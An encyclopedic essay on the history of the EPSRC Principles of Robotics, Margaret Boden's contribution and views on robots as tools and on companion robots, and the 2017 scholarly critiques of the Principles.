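# Margaret Boden and the EPSRC Principles of Robotics

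## How the Principles were written and what they say

The Principles of Robotics are a short code of ethics for the people who design, sell and use robots. Fourteen people drafted them in September 2010 at a meeting that two British research funders had called. One of those funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), put them online in 2011. The Principles consist of five rules and seven looser "high-level messages". Their central claim is that a robot is a tool whose goals are chosen by people, and that people are morally and legally responsible for what it does.

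Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was one of the fourteen. The University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025) describes her as a pioneer in cognitive science and artificial intelligence. *Margaret Boden*, a profile by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, says she helped to develop the world's first academic programme in cognitive science at Sussex.

### The Robotics Retreat

The idea for the workshop came out of an earlier meeting. On 24 November 2009 EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel, a group concerned with public attitudes to the research the council funded, heard two roboticists, Alan Winfield and Noel Sharkey, on the ethics of intelligent machines (Winfield 2009, *Robot ethics at the EPSRC societal issues panel*). Winfield argued, in a talk he later posted as *The Ethical Roboticist* (2010), that an intelligent robot both acts on its own and stirs people's feelings, whereas other machines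 do only one or the other. An autopilot or a thermostat acts on its own within limits, and a Ferrari or an iPod stirs feelings. He added that people may come to depend on an intelligent robot. The presentation led to an invitation to help organise the workshop, according to *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, an account of Winfield's work by his own university, the University of the West of England. EPSRC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) sponsored the workshop jointly.

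The Principles resulted from the Robotics Retreat, held over two and a half days at a New Forest hotel in the last week of September 2010. In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, a post he wrote there, Winfield (2010) counted about 25 people, with a core of robotics and AI researchers joined by academics from law, philosophy, psychology, performance and art history. Vivienne Parry chaired, Stephen Kemp led for EPSRC and Shearer West led for AHRC. Besides Boden and Winfield, the signatories included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards, the media scholar Sarah Kember, and Geoff Pegman of the Manchester firm RU Robotics.

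RCUK's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Timeline* (2013), a leaflet from the research councils' umbrella body, gives the official reason for the retreat, which was to have researchers "think more broadly" about the ethical and social effects of their work. Bryson (2016) gives a blunter account in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*. She recalls that EPSRC, or some body above it, feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that the participants heard this described as a severe threat to the economy. She adds that the government had in mind particular people who had been spreading fear of robots in the media, and that it wanted press attention to shift towards safety.

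Bryson was writing more than five years after the event, but an earlier source supports her account of the public mood. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, a post from the same week as the retreat, Edwards (2010) worried about moral panics like those over GM crops, the MMR vaccine and stem cells. The group raised the same worry in the commentary it attached to the Principles, warning that irresponsible colleagues could put roboticists in the position GM scientists were already in, where nothing they told the press made any difference.

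Nobody had asked the group for a document. According to Bryson, the councils wanted a discussion, or perhaps only to have held one, and the academics wanted something to show for their time. The academics spent much of the final day drafting and later extended some of the commentary by consensus.

### Laws for roboticists

The obvious starting point was the three laws that bind robots in Isaac Asimov's stories from 1942 onwards. A robot may not injure a human or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

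*Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), the first printed edition of the 2011 text, explains why the group rejected Asimov's laws. Asimov invented them to drive plots, and his stories show robots and people finding ways round them. They would also fail in practice, because no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, or reliably understand and obey every order when people themselves get confused about instructions. The group thought the most important objection was that the laws are addressed to the robot as if it were a person, when in real life a law can bind only the people who design and use robots. This objection would stand even if engineers solved the practical problems.

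Edwards describes this idea as a lightbulb moment at the retreat, and credits Winfield with the formula that the laws should be for roboticists, not for robots. She wrote that robots cannot reason with commands phrased in ordinary language, whereas the people who build, buy, operate and modify them understand both language and law. Winfield had always maintained that Asimov's laws were worthless for real robots, but he admitted in a post from the hotel that the exercise had changed his mind, because arguing about them had produced something useful. He also wrote that there can be no laws for robots because robots are not persons, "or at least not for the foreseeable future". The published Principles state that "Robots are simply not people", without that qualification.

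Edwards scribbled the first draft, which had three rules, on the back of an envelope and posted it on 1 October 2010. Her rules are recognisably the first three of the final five. The first opposed robots designed "solely or primarily to kill". A reader pointed out in a comment that this would forbid automated abattoirs, and the published rule refers to killing or harming humans, though it is unclear whether the comment influenced the change. Her second rule made humans responsible for the actions of robots. The final wording, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", adds an explicit denial that a robot can be a responsible agent, meaning someone who can rightly be held to account. Her third rule allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity", which the group later struck out. A small subgroup that included Winfield and Bryson worked on the draft and added two rules,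 on transparency and on naming whoever is responsible.

### The five rules

Each rule comes in a semi-legal wording and a plainer one for the general public, followed by a commentary. The two wordings do not always mean the same thing.

**Rule 1** begins by calling robots "multi-use tools". In the semi-legal version, nobody should design them "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except for national security. The plain version opposes designing them as weapons, with the same exception. The commentary compares robots with knives, which people can use to spread butter or to stab someone, and with the guns that farmers use on vermin. Most societies ban neither, though they may control them. A determined user could turn almost any robot to violence, so the rule applies to the designer's intended use.

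The exception caused much argument. According to Bryson, most of those present had pacifist leanings, but armies were already using robots as weapons, and the group came to think that the whole document would lose its influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. A reader of *Revisiting Asimov* (Winfield, 2011), the post that announced the Principles, immediately objected that "national security" can mean anything. Winfield replied that he was least happy with this part, but defended it as a pragmatic compromise. It would let roboticists on military projects accept the rest of the rules instead of dismissing them all, while still establishing that robots built to kill have no place in civil society. In a 2023 note, Bryson takes the rule to exclude lethal police robots as well, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. This reading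 is reasonable, but the commentary never mentions the police.

Rule 2 contains the main claim. After its sentence about responsible agents, the semi-legal version states that designers and operators should make robots comply, "as far as is practicable", with existing law and with fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy. The plain version keeps the part about the law but omits the sentence about who is responsible, so a member of the public who read only that version would miss the idea on which the rest depends.

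The group acknowledged in its commentary that no one is likely to build a law-breaking robot on purpose, but designers are not lawyers, and a robot that does its job as well as possible may infringe on something the law protects. It singled out privacy as especially difficult. Designers should consider such limits during design, for instance by fitting an off-switch. They must sometimes think ahead, because a robot may learn and change its behaviour. Users may make a robot do things its designers never foresaw, and an owner may have to supervise a user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. If a robot breaks the law, the responsibility always falls on "one or more human beings".

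Under **rule 3**, robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure "their safety and security". The plain wording adds only a comparison with other products. Bryson explains the rule as a correction of Asimov's third law, replacing the robot's duty to protect itself with protection for people from badly made robots. The commentary recommends the kind of regime that already covers toys and household appliances, with standards, kite-marks and software testing, and a way to show that a robot is secure against hackers.

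Edwards's phrase about safeguarding integrity disappeared at this point. According to the commentary, the group deleted a clause giving makers and owners the right to build in "self-defence" capabilities. Its example is a robot that shocks thieves or vandals with a built-in taser. Owners may protect their robots as they protect their cars, but a robot should never be "armed" to protect itself. The group knew that this went beyond existing law, under which the question would have been whether the owner had committed something like assault without reasonable excuse.

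The authors found rule 4 the hardest to express. In the semi-legal version, robots are "manufactured artefacts", no one should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". In the plain version, no one should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users, and there is no requirement for transparency.

The drafting was slow because the group did not want to ban the illusion. It thought that robot toys could give comfort and even a form of companionship to people who cannot keep pets, and that a robot may sometimes properly seem intelligent. But it worried that a manufacturer might tell an attached owner that the robot has needs, and that meeting them costs money. Winfield, answering comments on his 2011 post, mentioned the Tamagotchi, the electronic toy pet that children felt obliged to look after. So the rule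 has to permit the illusion while guaranteeing that anyone can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot is and "perhaps" what its makers built it to do. The group left open how people would do this, but suggested visible bar-codes, or a database in which a parent could look up what a child's robot does.

**Rule 5** is that the person with legal responsibility for a robot "should be attributed", meaning that people should be able to find out who is responsible for it. The group compared cars with pets in its commentary. In the UK, the vehicle licensing agency, DVLA, registers the keeper of every car, but when the commentary was written nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat. The group preferred the car model because people would want to stop a robot that was doing harm and might also want compensation. Bryson says that if you find an empty car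 smashed into your house, you can trace its owner by the number plate, and that you should be able to do the same if you find a robot there. The register might cover all robots, or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as one that roams the street or works in a school. Another possibility was a searchable online licence for each robot, naming its maker and the person who acquired it.

### A care robot under rules 2 to 5

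The commentary on rule 2 mentions a robot that watches a vulnerable patient around the clock and sends the data it collects to a hospital. Suppose a hospital buys such a robot and places it in the home of a man with a failing memory. After some months, it knocks him over in the hallway and he breaks a hip.

Rule 2 applies long before the fall. The designers and the hospital have to weigh the possible medical benefit of monitoring the man against his privacy and his right to run his own life, which includes refusing treatment. They should keep the recordings only for a limited time, and he should be able to turn the robot off. But an off-switch is not much use to someone who has forgotten that he is being recorded. Bryson warns that people may take a household robot for a pet or a trusted member of the family and forget its link to the outside world. Rule 4 is meant to address this by giving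 the man and his relatives a way to learn what the machine is and does.

After the fall, rule 3 raises the questions of whether the manufacturer tested the robot to a recognised standard and whether a bug or a hacker could have caused the accident. Rule 5 lets the family find out whom to approach first, probably the hospital, but it does not settle the claim. If the design was poor and hospital staff had also altered the settings, the manufacturer and the hospital could share the fault. The commentary relies on existing legal rules to divide it, with clarification or compulsory insurance if needed. The Principles completely rule out only one defence, that the robot was to blame.

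Responsibility is hard to assign if the robot learned the fatal habit by itself, in that hallway, after leaving the factory. Edwards had already asked in her post whether a manufacturer is negligent if it could not reasonably foresee what its robot might do after a few months of use. The Principles guarantee that some human is responsible but don't specify who. A reader of Winfield's 2011 post thought this would not hold up, because responsibility for self-governing machines gets "smeared" over so many people that none of them clearly has it. Winfield replied that more autonomy obliges designers to do more to ensure safety, which is sensible advice but doesn't settle who is liable for the man's death.

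### The messages, and the standing of the text

The group addressed the seven high-level messages to roboticists. It affirmed that robots could do society immense good and that responsible research deserves encouragement. This message was originally a "0th" rule, which the group added midway because the others sounded so negative. The group also warned that bad practice hurts everyone in the field, and urged roboticists to address obvious public concerns, show their commitment to the best standards, and work with lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and artists. In another message, it asked whether there should be limits on what researchers make openly available; it favoured open-source software but wondered what amateur hackers would do with robots. The last message commits roboticists to contacting journalists who print errors. Much of this concerns the reputation of robotics, which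 fits what Bryson remembers of the officials' motives.

EPSRC's draft went to the UK robotics community in February 2011 and to a workshop at the European Robotics Forum in Sweden in April. By early May it was online, with an article in *New Scientist* announcing it. Winfield called the text a first draft and a negotiated compromise, and invited criticism, which EPSRC was collecting. The authors described the rules as "a living document" meant to inform debate, not as "hard-and-fast laws". The wording stayed the same, apart from minor editorial corrections in the 2017 printing.

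The Principles never had legal force. When a reader told Edwards that existing law could already handle everything in her three rules, she largely agreed, though she said the two later rules went a little further. She said the rules were meant to give designers and users a blueprint and, above all, to reassure the public. Bryson admitted some confusion about whether a web page agreed by a set of experts counted as policy. Bryson (2016) concluded that anything that guides action is policy, so the Principles are policy only to the extent that governments, reviewers and companies treat them as guidelines. By then she could cite one example, British Standard 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots published that April. It drew heavily on the Principles and listed deception and anthropomorphism (treating machines as human) among its ethical hazards.

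## What Boden contributed and why she held humans responsible

The Principles list their fourteen authors alphabetically, from Boden to Winfield, so the citation "Boden et al." doesn't show that Boden was the main author. The 2017 printing lists Winfield as the author to contact.

### The evidence on authorship

Three participants wrote about the retreat in some detail, and although they are generous with credit, none of them credits Boden with a particular rule or phrase in these accounts. Edwards credited Winfield and Bryson with their parts in the drafting and thanked Kemp and Parry for running the event. She called the published rules the full "committee" version in *Return of the Robots! and Hay on Wye Festival!*, which she wrote under her blogging name, Pangloss (2011). Bryson gives Winfield much of the credit for keeping the Principles in the public mind afterwards. She also checked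 her memory of the drafting with other authors at the 2016 workshop in Sheffield, where AISB, the UK's learned society for AI, re-evaluated the Principles. She reports that they all agreed with her reconstruction.

After Boden died in July 2025, the University of Sussex credited her with a crucial part in "career-long discussions on the risks and benefits of AI" but did not mention the Principles. The seven colleagues who contributed to the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden* didn't mention them either. One of the seven, Blay Whitby, was among the Principles' fourteen authors and worked in the same Sussex department as Boden. He wrote about her teaching, her theory of creativity and her history of cognitive science. The full title of Bryson (2025), *Margaret Boden Obituary*, describes her as the "Cognitive Scientist Who Defined the Area of Computational Creativity".

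This silence does not prove much, because someone summing up a career of more than fifty years might well leave out a two-and-a-half-day meeting. Boden may have argued for much of the text there, but the record shows only that she took part and put her name to the result. Whitby calls her a leading authority on the human effects of AI, which probably explains why the councils wanted her there.

Boden's signature on the principles is weaker evidence of her opinions than it seems. Bryson knew of no author who was "entirely enamoured" with the final text, although all of them respected the way they had reached it. Bryson does remember "striking unanimity" among the academics that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, together with people's eagerness to identify with machines, because companies and governments could exploit both. According to Bryson, the participants, not the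 council officials, insisted that robots are not responsible parties and that users should not be deceived about what robots can do. Boden defended both positions in her own writing, but if all the participants agreed on them, her agreement doesn't show that she introduced either.

### Her own account of the Principles

Boden discussed the Principles in a short book for general readers, *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016). On page 167 she describes the retreat in the third person and does not say that she helped draft the rules. She cites four of the five rules and leaves out the third, that robots are products.

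Boden connects the four rules to her own concerns. Rule 1, on killing, addresses her worry about weapons, and rule 4, on deception, addresses her worry about machines that offer false companionship. She says rules 2 and 5 place moral responsibility on humans. This is a slightly generous reading of rule 5, which mentions only *legal* responsibility. It fits rule 2 better, since the group wrote in its commentary that responsibility for a robot's lawbreaking is both "legal and moral".

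The rule she left out may have interested her least, because it treats robots as ordinary consumer products and raises no question about minds. Her selection is good evidence of what she valued in the Principles in 2016, but we can infer little from it about what she had argued for six years earlier.

Boden's worries and her interest in responsibility were much older than the retreat. Her book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) had a chapter on the social significance of AI, at a time when few people outside the field had encountered a computer. *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (Bealing, 2018), a profile based on an interview with Boden, calls the book the world's first overview of AI. It contained no computer code and became a set text at Harvard, MIT and the Open University. Mike Sharples, who joined Sussex as a lecturer in 1984, remembers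 her "pioneering seminars" on the social implications of AI. In 2009, the year before the retreat, she sat on a panel of AI researchers that met at Asilomar in California to consider the field's long-term future.

Boden worried about what armed forces would do with the technology. In her 2017 Robohub article *Artificial intelligence*, she pointed out that automated weapons already existed and said they might eventually be able to select their own targets. She listed this alongside the loss of privacy and jobs as grounds for being "prudently pessimistic". She also dismissed the idea that robots would take over by improving their own intelligence.

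### Goals without needs

Boden called robots tools, but not out of a general disdain for machines. As a teenager, at the Festival of Britain in 1951, she was fascinated by Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, among the first robots to move about on their own. She spent her career trying to understand the mind by thinking of it as a machine, and she was interested in purpose from the start. Her doctoral thesis was on William McDougall, a psychologist who wrote about the nature of purpose, and in 1968 she read a paper called "Intentionality in Machines" to the Philosophy Society at Sussex. When she later argued that a computer's goals are not like a person's, she had been thinking about the comparison for half a century.

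She made the argument in a lecture at the Cambridge Union in June 2018. The abstract of Boden (2018), *Public Lecture by Professor Margaret Boden*, sets out its steps. Humans use their intelligence to achieve goals and satisfy needs. The needs are much the same for everyone and are the basis of caring about anything. Goals vary from person to person, but people accept a goal only in relation to their needs. Computers have no needs, so they cannot care.

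Boden thought the word "goal" covers two quite different things when it is applied to people and to computer programs. Few people share a woman's goal of running a marathon, but it makes sense because it serves needs that most people have, perhaps for company or for the respect of others, and she will be miserable if she breaks an ankle in the last week of training. A route-planning program has a goal in the sense that it keeps working out new routes to an address whenever the driver takes a wrong turn, but it loses nothing if the driver gives up and goes home.

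Boden adapted the lecture for Aeon magazine as *Robot says: Whatever* (2018), which begins with John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella who believes that something sets him apart from other people. He learns at the end that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the dying woman who was his companion for years. Boden writes that this makes him unusual among humans but not among AI systems, "for which nothing matters". The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes the essay's answer to whether robots would take over society: "they certainly won't want to". A computer's goals, she wrote, "are empty of feeling". A machine can also imitate an emotion without having it. The Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of the essay, *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions and motivations*, quotes her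 remark about one such case: "this wasn't real anxiety: the computer couldn't care less".

One can readily infer from Boden's premises that humans are responsible for what robots do. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian. The robot was pursuing someone else's goal, since the group's commentary on rule 2 describes robots as "designed to achieve goals and desires that humans specify". Blaming the robot would also be pointless. People respond to blame because they mind losing their money, their freedom or the good opinion of others, and if Boden is right, the robot minds nothing. So the people to hold accountable are those whose wishes the robot was serving.

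In *meh bots* (2018), the philosophy blogger at Conscious Entities agreed that no current computer has anything like human motivation, but thought Boden had not shown why human motives are special or why computers could never have them. This is a fair complaint. Boden has to answer that human motives rest on needs, but a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and stops working if it doesn't get there. If this is not a need, that is presumably because running down does not matter to the vacuum cleaner. But then Boden would be using mattering to explain needs, after using needs to explain why things matter. She could reply that needs belong to living things, which must find resources to stay alive. That would avoid the circular explanation, but she would still have to explain why only living things count.

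The blogger also objected that a robot could do a great deal of harm without caring about anything. This weakens Boden's reassurance about robots taking over, since a machine with a badly chosen goal can be dangerous without wanting power. Her view of responsibility is unaffected, and if anything, the people who choose an indifferent machine's goals have a heavier duty, because the machine will never hesitate on its own.

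### Companions and dignity

Boden felt most strongly about artificial companions, meaning robots or programs made to give a person conversation and emotional comfort. She did not object to most of what a machine might do in an old person's home. In the Robohub article she welcomed robots that fetch food from the fridge, and systems that inform and entertain a lonely person, monitor vital signs and alert a doctor or the family. She told Bealing she had "no problem" with a robot that plays music. But she objected to machines that were supposed to hold "emotionally sensible conversations", calling this "a terrible betrayal of someone's human dignity".

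Boden had two arguments against such machines and often gave them together. Her example of an automated telephone line shows the difference between them. She told Robohub readers that being passed from one recorded menu to another can be annoying for two reasons. Sometimes the caller cannot get an answer, because answering takes human intelligence. At other times the caller wants to express a feeling to a fellow human being, who would understand and might even share it. A better machine would remove only the first annoyance.

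The argument about dignity belongs with the second annoyance. A widow might tell her companion robot about the day her husband died, and it might reply that it is sorry she is sad. Boden thought these words were "literally meaningless" coming from a machine. Being sorry for someone involves caring what has happened to her, and the machine does not care about anything. On pages 161 and 162 of the 2016 book, Boden argued that such a show of sympathy betrays the user's dignity even when it makes the user happier. In the 2017 article, she asked how much dignity people with dementia would lose when such words "comfort" them.

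Her other argument is a prediction that machines would not be good enough at conversation. In the 2017 article she said a program might recognise a limited range of emotions from someone's vocabulary, intonation, pauses or facial expressions, but would never match an appropriate human response. She told Bealing it was "sheer fantasy" to imagine a machine conversing in a "rich and subtle way" with an intelligent and educated person about matters of human interest. Later chatbots have made this prediction look rash, but the dignity argument does not depend on it. If anything, the worry about dignity grows as the conversation improves, because a clumsy robot is less likely to draw out a widow's memories.

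The dignity argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a robot's words are empty to the claim that they injure the person hearing them. People are moved by novels and find comfort in old letters, and nobody thinks this degrades them. Bryson makes a similar point about fictional characters to suggest that a robot could engage people's emotions without deceiving them. Boden could answer that a robot, unlike a novel, gives a false impression of listening. That is a good answer when the user is confused or misled, as someone with dementia may be. It is less convincing for a widow who knows what the robot is and likes talking to it anyway, and Boden doesn't explain why the widow's judgement about her own dignity should count for so little.

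The usual defence of companion robots is that many of their users would otherwise be alone. In the 2018 interview, Boden replied that being alone is terrible too, "but I don't think it's worse". Few people who have sat with a lonely relative would find this obvious. She proposed a third option, which was to keep people in caring jobs, give those jobs more respect and better pay, and use robots to help the carers. This proposal concerns what society should pay for, and it offers little to someone whose council has already cut their care visits.

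Her position is much stricter than the rule she signed. Rule 4 does not ban the illusion of feeling, so a companion sold at a fair price with a clear label would pass. Boden would still have called it a betrayal if it offered sympathy. She may have seen no conflict between this view and the group's welcome for comforting robot toys, because a toy that replaces a cat does not talk to people about bereavement. But her name on the commentary is weak evidence of how she felt about talking companions.

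### Whether a robot must always be a tool

The Principles describe robots as tools without saying whether every possible robot would be one. In *AI: Its Nature and Future*, Boden sees no obstacle in principle to human-level AI, with the possible exception of consciousness. Chace, in *Professor Margaret Boden's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, reports that she took pains to make the same point to an audience in Cambridge, while telling them not to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities, within the next century.

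Her doubts were about how hard the work would be. Silicon Republic's *AI hype prompts awareness of human side* quotes her calling a forecast of AGI by 2030, then thirteen years off, "nonsense", because people did not realise "how rich and subtle human thinking is". In the Robohub article she called AGI a "pipe dream" that someone might achieve one day, but certainly not in "our foreseeable future". Winfield had hedged similarly at the retreat when he denied that robots are persons. At other times Boden said "never", for example about machines matching a human response to someone's feelings. She seems to have moved between saying that something would not happen for a very long time and saying that it would never happen, without marking the difference.

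Boden's 2018 lecture is harder to reconcile with her book. The claim that computers can't care is compatible with human-level AI, since a machine could presumably equal humans at every intellectual task and still have no needs. It would then be a brilliant tool, and people would still be responsible for what it did. The difficulty is consciousness, because things might go well or badly for a conscious machine, and it might then care how they went. The book leaves open whether a machine could be conscious, but the lecture's abstract states flatly that computers can't care. That claim is well supported for the computers of 2018. Extending it to all possible machines would require an argument that consciousness or needs cannot be built, which the book does not claim.

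Boden most likely accepted "tool" as a true description of any robot that people would build in her lifetime or for long afterwards, which was enough for a set of rules addressed to designers in 2010. Bryson supports the same rules on different grounds. She allows that engineers might be able to build a robot that suffers, but argues that doing so would be as wrong as fitting a car with faulty brakes, so robots should remain things that people can own with a clear conscience. Boden's reason for treating robots as tools depends on what they are like, and would no longer apply if somebody built one to which things mattered.

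## The 2017 special issue and the objections to calling robots tools

AISB held a workshop on the Principles in Sheffield on 4 April 2016, when they were five years old. Tony Prescott, a University of Sheffield psychologist who works on companion robots, chaired it. Winfield and Bryson, two of the Principles' fourteen authors, sat on the organising committee.

The special issue of *Connection Science* grew out of the meeting. Its editorial, *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017), lists the three tests the organisers set in an open call for commentaries. The first, validity, was whether the Principles are right about what robots are, for instance that they are tools and products, and about how people and robots relate. The second, sufficiency, was whether the Principles cover all the important problems of regulating robots. The third, utility, was whether developers,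 users and lawmakers could work with such unspecific rules, and with exceptions like the one for national security.

The organisers received fourteen papers and accepted them all. The special issue included revised versions, along with one paper on why robots should not decide to kill, which Noel Sharkey wrote after the workshop.

The participants also voted on fourteen proposed "amendments, additions, or reflections". In their editorial, Prescott and Szollosy report that nine passed by majority vote, but their breakdown accounts for only seven, six with at least 67 per cent in favour and one with 53 per cent. They put several others between 33 and 47 per cent and do not explain the remaining two majorities. The group was probably small. If the same people voted each time, fifteen is the smallest number that could produce all four percentages, with five, seven, eight and ten votes in favour.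 The participants agreed unanimously that the Principles "should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process".

### The reprint and Boden's part in it

The special issue did not amend the Principles. The 2011 text appears first after the editorial, under the names of Boden and her thirteen co-authors. The journal received this paper in August 2016, four months after the Sheffield vote. Boden and colleagues made minor corrections and added a short afterword, saying that their purpose "is not to revise or extend" the Principles. In the rest of the afterword, they discuss the Principles' influence, mentioning the British Standard, Wikipedia and an *AI Magazine* article on research priorities for beneficial AI.

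Boden contributed nothing to the special issue apart from the reprint, so it contains no reply from her to the critics. The issue consists of two numbers, 29/2 and 29/3, and in the contents lists of dblp's *Connection Science, Volume 29*, her name appears in them only on the reprint. She is also absent from *2016 aisb robotics.bib*, a bibliography of the fourteen workshop papers. Her own article in the journal that year, "Is deep dreaming the new collage?", came out in the next number, 29/4, which was unrelated to the Principles. Three of her co-authors wrote commentaries: Bryson, Edwards (with Burkhard Schafer) and Tom Sorell (with Heather Draper). The reprint lists its authors alphabetically, so her name there is no evidence that she wrote the afterword.

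Bryson did most of the defending. She accepted that there should be some way to update the Principles, but thought a policy should be harder to change than to adopt, as national constitutions usually are. She also thought a replacement should take government and experts at least as much effort as the original had. According to a note on the workshop from Oxford's computer science department, however, keeping a code of ethics open to debate in such a fast-moving field matters at least as much as getting it right. The Sheffield vote is compatible with both positions, because the participants asked for a thorough process and did not treat their own show of hands that afternoon as one.

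### From "tools" to "just tools"

In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) accepts that most present robots are little more than tools, but he objects to a shift in the wording of the Principles. Rule 1 calls robots "multi-use tools", which is easy to accept in a discussion of how the same machine can help or harm. The commentary on rule 2 calls them "just tools", and the preamble calls them "simply tools of various kinds". This stronger wording rules out a robot being both a tool and something else. Prescott thinks the group turned a fact about most current robots into a claim about what any robot must be.

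He gives a companion as an example of something else a robot could be. People use tools but have relationships with companions, and he sees no reason why a robot could not be both. He finds the group dismissive on this point because it discusses companion robots as toys for people who cannot keep pets. (He declares an interest as a director of a company that develops companion and assistive robots.) He also questions the contrast between real intelligence or emotion and a robot's imitation of it. Scientists still disagree about what emotions and intelligence are in human beings, so he thinks nobody can say in advance that machines cannot have them.

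Prescott then separates what robots are (their ontological status) from how people see them. Combining the two gives four situations, and he argues that the Principles deal with only the one in the top left of this table.

| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as having minds of some kind |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are just tools | Makers and users must accept responsibility, and must not disguise the machine | People become attached to robots, or worry that they suffer, even when the machinery is obvious |
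| Robots have some psychological capacities | People may mistreat something that can suffer, or not notice that they have built it | People have to live alongside a new kind of being |

Bryson's general answer is that the Principles "do not seek to determine what is possible". They advise on how to fit robots into existing law, for a public that might otherwise blame a badly made robot itself for the damage. This answers the complaint that the group had ruled out thinking machines forever. But Prescott had noticed that the group wrote that robots *are* tools, not that designers should keep them that way, and a reader who has only the text will take it as a statement of fact. Winfield's qualification at the hotel, "at least not for the foreseeable future", would have answered much of the objection if the published version had included it.

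Bryson also argues that AI is by definition an artefact, something people have made and are answerable for. This is true, but it supports the wording of rule 4 ("manufactured artefacts") better than it supports "just tools", because people are answerable for making a thing whether or not it has experiences of its own.

### Attachment without deception

The top right of the table requires no speculation about future machines. Prescott describes a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as living beings, usually people, although nothing disguised what they were. Prescott also mentions Japanese owners who mourned their Aibo robot dogs, and a proposal in South Korea's "Robot Ethics Charter" to make it unlawful to damage a robot deliberately. Such a law seems less odd if its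 purpose is to respect people's feelings about robots. He concludes that it may be naive to expect transparency to determine how people treat robots.

He does not think these people are confused. Someone watching the animation can follow it as a story while knowing that it consists of moving shapes, just as a theatre audience can weep at a death they know is acted. He cites some evidence that people more readily credit robots with beliefs and goals than with inner experience, so they may already regard robots as more than machines and less than human.

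Prescott and Bryson agree more on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. Some roboticists had complained that rule 4 would ruin useful applications, because a robot has to deceive lonely people to comfort them. Bryson replied that this is an empirical claim, and probably false, given how strongly people respond to characters they know to be fictional. If experiments did show that comfort requires deception, people could then debate whether the benefit was worth it. Prescott's example of a theatre audience supports her view that comfort probably doesn't require deception.

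But the same evidence is a problem for rule 4. The group feared that a manufacturer might exploit an owner's attachment, and its remedy was to let the owner "lift the curtain". Suppose the maker of a robot dog triples the price of repairs. An owner who has read the manual and never believed the dog was alive may still pay because she is attached to it, and transparency does not remove that attachment. Bryson's reply shows that companion robots can be made without deceiving their owners, but manufacturers could still use them to exploit people.

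### Robots that might suffer

Prescott's most serious case is a robot that can suffer while everyone treats it as a tool. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2009 that engineers might build such a machine without realising it. Prescott thinks this is unlikely in the near term but a possible risk later on. One prominent theory ties consciousness to how a system integrates information, which need not involve living tissue. Neurologists were asking whether islands of activity in the brains of "locked-in" patients could amount to a minimal consciousness, and other researchers were debating whether fish feel pain. If consciousness does not require a whole human brain, an artificial system might not need to match one to be conscious. Prescott says none of this shows that such robots exist, but it does show that ethicists should be asking how anyone would know if they did.

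He can even cite Bryson, who proposed in 2009 that existing robots might already meet some common criteria for a simple form of consciousness. She has since argued that consciousness alone may not give a robot any moral claim on people.

Bryson argues that rule 4 could still apply if AI changed what it means to be a machine. The rule requires a robot's machine nature to be transparent, so makers could comply by disclosing the changed nature. But if they truthfully disclosed that a robot feels pain, they would satisfy rule 4 while contradicting the phrase "just tools" elsewhere in the principles. Makers also cannot disclose what they do not know, which is the situation Metzinger described.

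Bryson's argument from ownership is much stronger. Companies make robots and people own them. Owning a person is wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is a person, psychologically or morally. Her conclusion is about what to build, not about demoting any person-like robots that already exist. It becomes more urgent if Prescott is right that such robots are possible.

But the group never wrote this rule. None of the five rules forbids building a robot that can suffer, and Bryson concedes that the Principles do "not go to this extreme of futurism". (In a reply to a reader of her post, she went further and said that the "entire point" of the Principles was that it would be unethical to make and sell something to which people had obligations.) Another reader suggested that a future version could put "a visible stop marker on certain lines of development", which would turn her argument into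 an actual rule. However, if somebody broke such a ban by accident, it would not help the owner of the suffering robot decide how to treat it, or whether to go on owning it at all.

Prescott also worries that people convinced that robots are "just tools" might miss the early signs of an AI improving itself beyond human control. In his experience, this kind of topic interests and concerns the public and journalists most, and he thinks that insisting on "just tools" could come across as condescending. One of the group's own high-level messages was that roboticists should address obvious public concerns, including those of science fiction writers.

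### What counts as a robot, and as a human

Deciding whether all robots are tools requires knowing which things are robots. Voiculescu (2017), in *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, concluded that the Principles offer no definition that is both clear and flexible enough to allow for future technology. She thinks they deal fairly well with present machines, but traces several tensions over regulation to this gap. The group described robots as tools, products, pieces of technology and manufactured artefacts, but these descriptions don't distinguish robots from other manufactured tools, such as kettles.

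The gap hardly matters for rule 3. As Bryson points out, a robot might be a car or a power tool, and its maker should have the same responsibility for it as for any other car or power tool. The gap matters more for rules 4 and 5, where the group asked for things that ordinary product law did not already provide. An official setting up the register of robots that the group suggested would have to decide whether to include robot vacuum cleaners, or a companion program that runs on a phone and has no body. The Principles give no guidance on either. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017) made a related complaint in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics in regard to key research topics*. They drew the five rules as a diagram and found that the rules overlap, may not be sufficient, and do not explicitly reflect the real ethical challenges of future research.

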